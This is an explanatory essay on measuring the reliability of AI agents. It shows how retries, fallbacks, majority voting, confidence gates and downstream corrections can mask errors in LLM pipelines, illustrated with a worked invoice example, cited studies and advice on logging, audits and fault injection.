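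Consistency covers whether repeated runs have the same result, take similar actions and use similar resources. For the result, they run each task several times and calculate

outcome consistency = average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

where p is the share of runs that succeed. With five runs, a task contributes 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four succeed and 0.04 if three do. An agent that always fails is therefore perfectly consistent, so the measure means little without the success rate. An agent that succeeds half of the time at random would score about 0.2 rather than 0, because five runs sometimes agree by chance.

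Robustness compares the success rate under some disturbance with the normal rate:

robustness = success rate with the disturbance / normal success rate

The result is capped at 1. An agent that drops from 80% to 60% has a robustness of 0.75. The disturbances are faults in the agent's tools, changes in data formats and reworded instructions.

Predictability is 1 minus the Brier score of the confidence that the agent states after finishing a task. Rabanser and colleagues intend their measures to be independent of an agent's capability, but predictability isn't fully independent of it, because the base-rate term of the Brier score depends on how often the agent succeeds.

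The overall score is the average of the three measures. The researchers report safety separately, as the frequency and severity of rule violations, because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

The evaluation covered 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026, from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The tasks were 165 questions from GAIA and 26 simulated airline customer-service cases from τ-bench. The original τ-bench had 50 airline cases, but 24 were removed because earlier work had found errors in them. The most noticeable effect of removing them was an improvement in measured calibration.

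Reliability improved much less than accuracy over the two years. It rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for all models, even though the researchers set the temperature to zero wherever they could to reduce randomness. Agents tended to take the same kinds of actions in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can attempt a task in more ways.

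Most agents coped well with tool faults and changed formats but were more sensitive to reworded instructions. The result for faults is less reassuring than it sounds because the test included hardly any silent failures. The researchers disrupted 20% of tool calls, and 90% of these faults were timeouts, error messages, rate limits or lost connections. The other 10% were incomplete, malformed or empty responses. None was a plausible but wrong value, such as an incorrect invoice amount.

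The test was also mild. In the published pseudocode, the program that inserts a fault also tries up to three times to recover from it, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three attempts fail 10.5% of the time, so only about 2% of all calls would return a fault to the agent. A pipeline test of recovery should record how many faults reach the step under test.

The agents' stated confidence was better calibrated in newer models, particularly Anthropic's Claude models. Ranking quality generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than older ones.

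Rabanser and colleagues also compared rejecting the lowest-confidence tasks to rejecting tasks at random. On GAIA, most models did at least modestly better than random. On τ-bench, most did no better, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 had a modest advantage. With just 26 cases, a small advantage would be hard to detect. Still, these results give a company little reason to expect that using such a confidence score as a gate for similar customer-service work would beat random rejection.

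## When a mitigation hides failures

A company can test a mitigation on invoices whose correct amounts it knows. Once the mitigation is in daily use, the company mostly sees rejections, error messages and complaints, which can all become rarer while the errors remain. Masking happens when a mitigation removes the visible sign of an error but leaves the error or its cause in place.

### Masking in fault-tolerant computing

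Engineers of fault-tolerant computers mask faults deliberately. Suppose three computers do every calculation, and a voting program passes on any result that at least two of them share. If each computer is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least two are wrong in about 0.03% of calculations. If one computer then breaks and always gives a wrong result, the other two still outvote it in 98% of calculations. But the system now lacks a correct majority in 2% of calculations, about 67 times as often as before.

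Avižienis and colleagues warn that masking can hide a gradual and eventually fatal loss of the redundancy that protects a system. Practical systems therefore usually combine masking with error detection. In the example, the voting program could record which computer it outvotes, which would reveal the broken one within minutes.

Masking can do more immediate harm in an AI pipeline, where a mitigation may turn a visible failure into a wrong output that looks correct. The three computers, by comparison, still deliver correct results while their safety margin shrinks.

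### Retrying until a check passes

In an invented example, a model reads the amounts on 1,000 invoices. It is correct 95% of the time on the 800 easy invoices and 5% of the time on the 200 hard ones. An automatic check accepts 95% of correct amounts and 10% of wrong ones. After one attempt at each invoice, the check has rejected about 245 amounts and accepted 23 wrong ones.

The company doesn't want to review 245 invoices, so the program rereads each rejected invoice until the check accepts the amount. The table assumes every attempt is independent.

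| Attempts allowed | Invoices still rejected | Wrong amounts accepted in total | Error rate among amounts accepted at the last attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 245 | 23 | 3% |
| 2 | 154 | 40 | 18% |
| 3 | 127 | 54 | 52% |
| 10 | 43 | 109 | 67% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 138 | – |

With unlimited attempts, the rejections disappear, but there are six times as many silent failures. The easy invoices pass quickly, so after two attempts 147 of the 154 remaining invoices are hard. On hard invoices, the check accepts wrong amounts twice as often as correct ones, because far more of the amounts are wrong.

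*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives the general formula. If a is the probability that an attempt is correct and accepted, and b is the probability that it is wrong and accepted, the share of wrong outputs after retrying until acceptance is

b/(a + b)

This is 0.095/(0.0475 + 0.095), or two thirds, for a hard invoice and about 0.5% for an easy one. An engineer who puts the average accuracy of 77% into the formula would expect about 30 wrong amounts instead of 138, because the average combines hard and easy invoices.

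Unlimited retries are still better than having no check, which would let through 230 wrong amounts. They also produce about 862 correct amounts without human help, compared with 732 after one attempt. At the earlier prices of €200 for a wrong payment and €5 for a review, allowing a second attempt saves about €460 in reviews but adds about €3,300 in wrong payments. A second attempt would save money only if an error cost less than about 5.5 times as much as a review.

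Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in computer programs written by language models. They checked each program with a small set of tests, then used a much larger set of hidden tests to find which of the passing programs were wrong. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the small set and failed the large one. Some of these models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. When the researchers assigned a penalty to wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below 10 and sometimes zero. The models are old, but the same arithmetic applies to any model on tasks it usually gets wrong.

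Real retries aren't independent, though. According to *Why Retrying Fails* (2026), the coding agent USEagent solved 33% of its tasks at the first attempt and 50% within five fresh attempts. If every attempt had an independent 33% chance of success, five attempts would have solved 87% of the tasks. The tasks differed in difficulty, as the invoices do here. For another agent, which made three attempts in the same context, the success rate rose only from 76% to 81%. The paper attributes this to the failed attempts left in the context, but it fits its model to this one result, so differences in difficulty could explain the result just as well.

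Retries mask errors when the attempts vary enough for a wrong amount to pass the check. If the model returns the same wrong amount each time and the check always gives the same verdict, the invoice stays rejected, so retrying wastes computation but doesn't mask the error.

The number of errors that pass the check depends on its false-acceptance rate (10% in the example), which is easy to underestimate. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) tested a method that estimates this rate by running a check repeatedly on the same output and seeing how often it accepts. The estimate was 16 to 31 percentage points too low in all eight tests with Qwen models. If the true rate in the invoice example were 30%, unlimited retries would leave about 185 wrong amounts. The method can't be used for a check that always gives the same verdict on the same output, so the engineer has to measure the rate on a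 test set.

A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If both checks have to accept an amount and they err independently, unlimited retries leave about 35 wrong amounts instead of 138, but a hard invoice takes 18 attempts on average instead of 7. The second check catches no additional errors if it accepts every wrong amount that the first accepts.

### Fallbacks and swallowed errors

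A program can fall back on another source instead of trying again. Suppose that whenever the model doesn't respond, the program uses the amount from the supplier's previous invoice, which is right 60% of the time. If the model fails to respond for 50 of 1,000 invoices, the company pays about 20 wrong amounts. If an outage raises the number of failures to 300, it pays about 120. In both cases, the company's records show 1,000 completed invoices and no failures.

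In *Failure Atlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) describe two failures they found while stress-testing software that passes requests to several model providers. In the first, which was visible, a provider had a brief fault and 100 agents all retried at the same fixed interval. Together they exceeded the provider's usage limit each time, and a quarter of the requests failed permanently. In the second, two processes updated the same conversation at once, and one overwrote what the other had added. The model then answered without part of the conversation, but the server reported success for every request. Pandey and Singh noticed only because they were also measuring how consistent the answers were.

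*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) gives a much longer record of such failures, covering 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as writing a daily digest, and sends the results to its owner by chat. In every incident, all automatic indicators showed the assistant as healthy while it was failing. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. About 70% of them came to light because a person noticed something odd in the output, although the system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks.

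In one incident, the assistant turned an error message into a news analysis:

1. A malformed character in text from the web cut off a request to a model, and the server replied with the error "Bad JSON".
2. A logging function wrote the error to the same channel as the model's results, so the program stored the error messages as if they were findings from the owner's notes.
3. Another model call, with instructions to look for themes across these findings, wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models.)
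4. The assistant sent this to the owner as a routine digest.

Each component worked as designed. Wu calls the result a fail-plausible failure. The most important repair was to send diagnostic messages to a separate channel, which required changing one command.

A fallback can hide failures even when it doesn't use a model. In one program, when the model call for a weekly review failed, a simple filter put together leftover headings and sent them as the review, and the program recorded that a model had written it. The result looked plausible enough that nobody noticed for weeks.

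Other errors lost their meaning before they reached the owner. For two days, an evening digest failed with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" because daytime jobs had used up a provider's free quota. The provider's response included this explanation, but three programs in turn shortened the message until nothing useful remained.

In the 60-day failure, the operating system was blocking a backup. It also blocked the programs Wu used to investigate, which returned empty results that were recorded as normal. An empty result can mean either that there was nothing to find or that the program lacked permission to search, so the log has to show which one occurred.

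These figures describe one system with an unusually attentive owner. The owner and an AI assistant, which also helped write the paper, classified the incidents without independent annotators. The study includes only failures that the tests missed and someone eventually noticed. This selection partly explains the tests' poor record, and it may leave out the failures that went unnoticed the longest.

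There is less evidence from across many organisations. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) classified 53% of 36 publicly documented incidents as silent. Public reports are a poor sample because they omit silent failures that nobody discovers, and minor visible failures rarely attract attention.

### Voting among models that share errors

Voting can make a wrong answer look more certain. Suppose the program reads each of the 800 easy and 200 hard invoices five times and takes the majority amount, and all wrong readings of the same invoice give the same amount. The vote fixes nearly every error on the easy invoices but gets nearly every hard one wrong. Voting reduces the number of wrong amounts from 230 with a single reading to about 201.

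Accepting only unanimous results doesn't lower the error rate here. All five readings agree on the amount for about 774 invoices, and 155 of those amounts are wrong. That is an error rate of 20%, the same as when the program accepts every majority result.

More votes wouldn't help either. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, as the number of voters grows, the error rate of the majority approaches the share of cases in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. For the invoices, that share is 20%.

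Repeated runs of one model can be so similar that combining them by vote has almost no effect. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), models predicted how individual voters would vote. Claude gave the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and Llama did so for 84% to 90%. For the group of voters the models represented worst, using five runs instead of one did not improve accuracy by more than chance could explain.

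*Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-OSS 20B checked mathematical solutions, some of which the researchers had altered. On one measure for the altered solutions, voting lowered the model's score from 76% to 32%. If these scores are shares of correct answers, voting alone can't explain the drop, because when single answers are right 76% of the time on average, a majority of answers drawn in the same way must be right at least 53% of the time. Something else probably differed as well, such as the settings used to generate the answers.

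Using different models does not eliminate shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. For 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. For 349 models on another set, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

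Newer models show the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied language-model judges. They convert the average correlation ρ between the errors of n judges into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n/(1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

Five small open models, each given two prompts, produced ten judgements per question. These judgements had a correlation of 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judgements. Judgements from GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judgements.

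This number measures how much the votes vary together and doesn't predict the majority's accuracy. But the accuracy figures also suggest that the models' errors were correlated. The three strong models were right 92% of the time on average, and their majority was right 93.3% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

Shared errors also affect conclusions drawn from many votes. Hossain and colleagues used the ten judgements to compare two sets of responses on samples of 100 questions. In up to 28% of the samples, the difference was statistically significant when they counted every vote as separate evidence, but not when they counted each question once.

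Mixing strong and weak models made the errors more varied but did not always improve the result. On one dataset, the majority vote of a mix of 11 judges was more accurate than that of any other group tested. On another, the three strong models scored 93.3% by themselves, compared with 91.5% for the mix.

Correlations from forecasting tests can exaggerate how prone models are to making the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. But when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecast is off in the same direction, even if the forecasters have nothing else in common, so some of this correlation comes from the events rather than the models.

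Voting can still be useful. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with about 75% for the average model and 90.5% for the best. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help, but the vote was much better than picking a model at random, and a company can choose the best model only after testing the candidates on questions with known answers.

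### Rejection that harms a group

A gate can lower the overall error rate while raising it for a particular group. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested this on five datasets of photos, X-rays and text. In each dataset, models tend to rely on a misleading clue. For example, a model trained to detect fluid around the lungs can instead learn to detect the chest tube that doctors use to treat it. It then misses patients with fluid but no tube, who most need a diagnosis.

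Rejecting the least certain predictions raised average accuracy on all five datasets. But on one, where the task was to recognise hair colour in photos of faces, it lowered accuracy for the worst-performing group. On three others, accuracy for the worst-performing group rose at some thresholds and fell at others. On the fifth, where the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, rejecting half of all predictions raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-performing group and from 77% to 95% for the second worst.

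A calculation shows how this can happen. A prediction's signed score is its score if the prediction is correct and minus its score if the prediction is wrong. Suppose signed scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each of two groups, with a mean of +0.5 in group A and −0.5 in group B. Group A makes up 90% of cases. A gate rejects every prediction whose unsigned score is below 1.

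| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a gate | 69% | 31% | 65% |
| Accuracy among accepted predictions | 82% | 18% | 76% |

In group B, the predictions with the highest scores are mostly wrong, so a stricter gate removes correct predictions faster than wrong ones. Jones and colleagues prove more generally that if the curve is symmetric and meets a further condition on its shape, a stricter gate raises accuracy for groups that start above 50% and lowers it for groups that start below.

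The gate in the table rejects the same share of both groups, so comparing rejection rates wouldn't reveal the harm. A stricter threshold for group B wouldn't protect that group, so the company would have to review all of the group's cases or improve the model.

When Jones and colleagues trained the models to do well on their worst-performing group, a gate raised accuracy for every group. This training requires a group label for every training example. The models were image and text classifiers from 2020 or earlier, and the researchers picked datasets on which such models were known to fail, so the results show that a gate can harm a group, but not how often this happens with current language models.

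### Corrections tuned to an upstream error

A later step can also hide an upstream error by compensating for it. Suppose a model always reads the net amount on one supplier's invoices, although the company owes the gross amount, which is 20% higher. An engineer adds a rule to the payment program that raises this supplier's amounts by 20%. The company now correctly pays €1,200 on an invoice for €1,000 net, and the complaints stop.

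Then the model's provider releases a better version that reads the gross amount. The rule now raises the correct €1,200 to €1,440, so every payment to this supplier is wrong again. Before the update, any other program that used the extracted amounts, such as one that plans budgets, had been receiving the wrong figure.

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues call such chains of corrections "correction cascades". They warn that a cascade can make it impossible to improve one component without making the whole system worse. The self-defeating improvements that Wu, Guo and colleagues studied are harder to fix, because they remain after engineers retrain the later models. In the invoice example, engineers only need to remember that the rule exists and delete it.

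Correcting the model would avoid the problem, but a company that buys access to a model often can't do that. It can at least attach the rule to a particular model version, so that a model update disables the rule and alerts an engineer.

### When masking is acceptable

A mitigation can mask failures and still record them. Masking is arguably its purpose, since a supplier who receives the right amount doesn't care whether the program needed one attempt or three. Server memory corrects small errors automatically, and nobody would want a warning for each one, but it also counts the corrections so that an operator can replace a module before it fails completely.

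This reply is right about errors that the mitigation corrects. If the company counts them, it gets correct payments and learns when the model is getting worse. The reply is less convincing for retries, because a counter can record the 245 first rejections but not the 138 wrong amounts that the check eventually accepts.

### Tests that expose masking

The easiest test is to log errors before any mitigation acts on them. Suppose the share of hard invoices doubles from 20% to 40%. With unlimited retries, accepted errors rise from 138 to 270, but final rejections stay at zero. A log of first attempts would show rejections rising from 245 to about 400. For other mitigations, the log should record every fallback, every vote that wasn't unanimous and every value before a later step corrects it.

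If the log records the number of attempts, a clerk can also use it to find errors. In the original batch, the check accepts about 154 amounts at the third attempt or later, and about 98 of them are wrong. A clerk who reviews only these invoices can find most of the errors.

Random audits of accepted outputs can find errors that do not show up in the log, such as a wrong amount that the check accepts at the first attempt. An audit of 100 randomly chosen amounts would find about 14 errors if retries were unlimited and about 3 if only one attempt was allowed. To detect harm to a small group, the company has to sample that group separately, because a general sample of 100 would contain only about two cases from a group that makes up 2% of all outputs.

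A person or an independent source should supply the correct answers for an audit. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overestimate the accuracy of weaker models because the judge and the model make some of the same errors. They recommend measuring this bias for each pair of model and judge on questions with known answers.

An engineer can introduce a fault on purpose to see whether a check or alarm responds. Avižienis and colleagues describe this method, called fault injection, and point out that the mechanisms that protect a system need protection themselves. In the invoice example, the engineer could feed the check 50 amounts known to be wrong. If the check's false-acceptance rate is 10%, it should accept about five, and it would accept ten or more in only about 2% of such tests. So if it does accept ten or more, its false-acceptance rate is probably higher than 10%.

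Wu adopted this practice for every new guard, and soon one failed to raise an alarm when it should have. The program that ran the checks was reading the wrong field for their code, so 67 checks had been running no code and reporting success for months. In another incident, an automatic tool introduced the same programming error into eight scripts. A safety mechanism caught the error and let the scripts continue, so all eight skipped a new check while every test passed.

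The test should continue until the alarm reaches a person. During a nine-hour outage of Wu's assistant, a quiet-hours filter held back the alerts, a monitoring program logged a warning without notifying anyone, and a restart script reported success without checking whether the restart had worked. An alert sent through the broken system will probably not arrive.

Breaking guards on purpose tests only for failures that somebody has thought of. Wu reviewed 15 incidents and found that the existing checks could not have fully caught any of them in advance. In 12 cases, nobody had considered that kind of failure. The checks added afterwards would at least partly prevent 13 of the 15 from recurring. To find new kinds of failure, Wu spends half an hour a week reading the assistant's messages as a user would, and this continued to find more problems than the automatic checks did.
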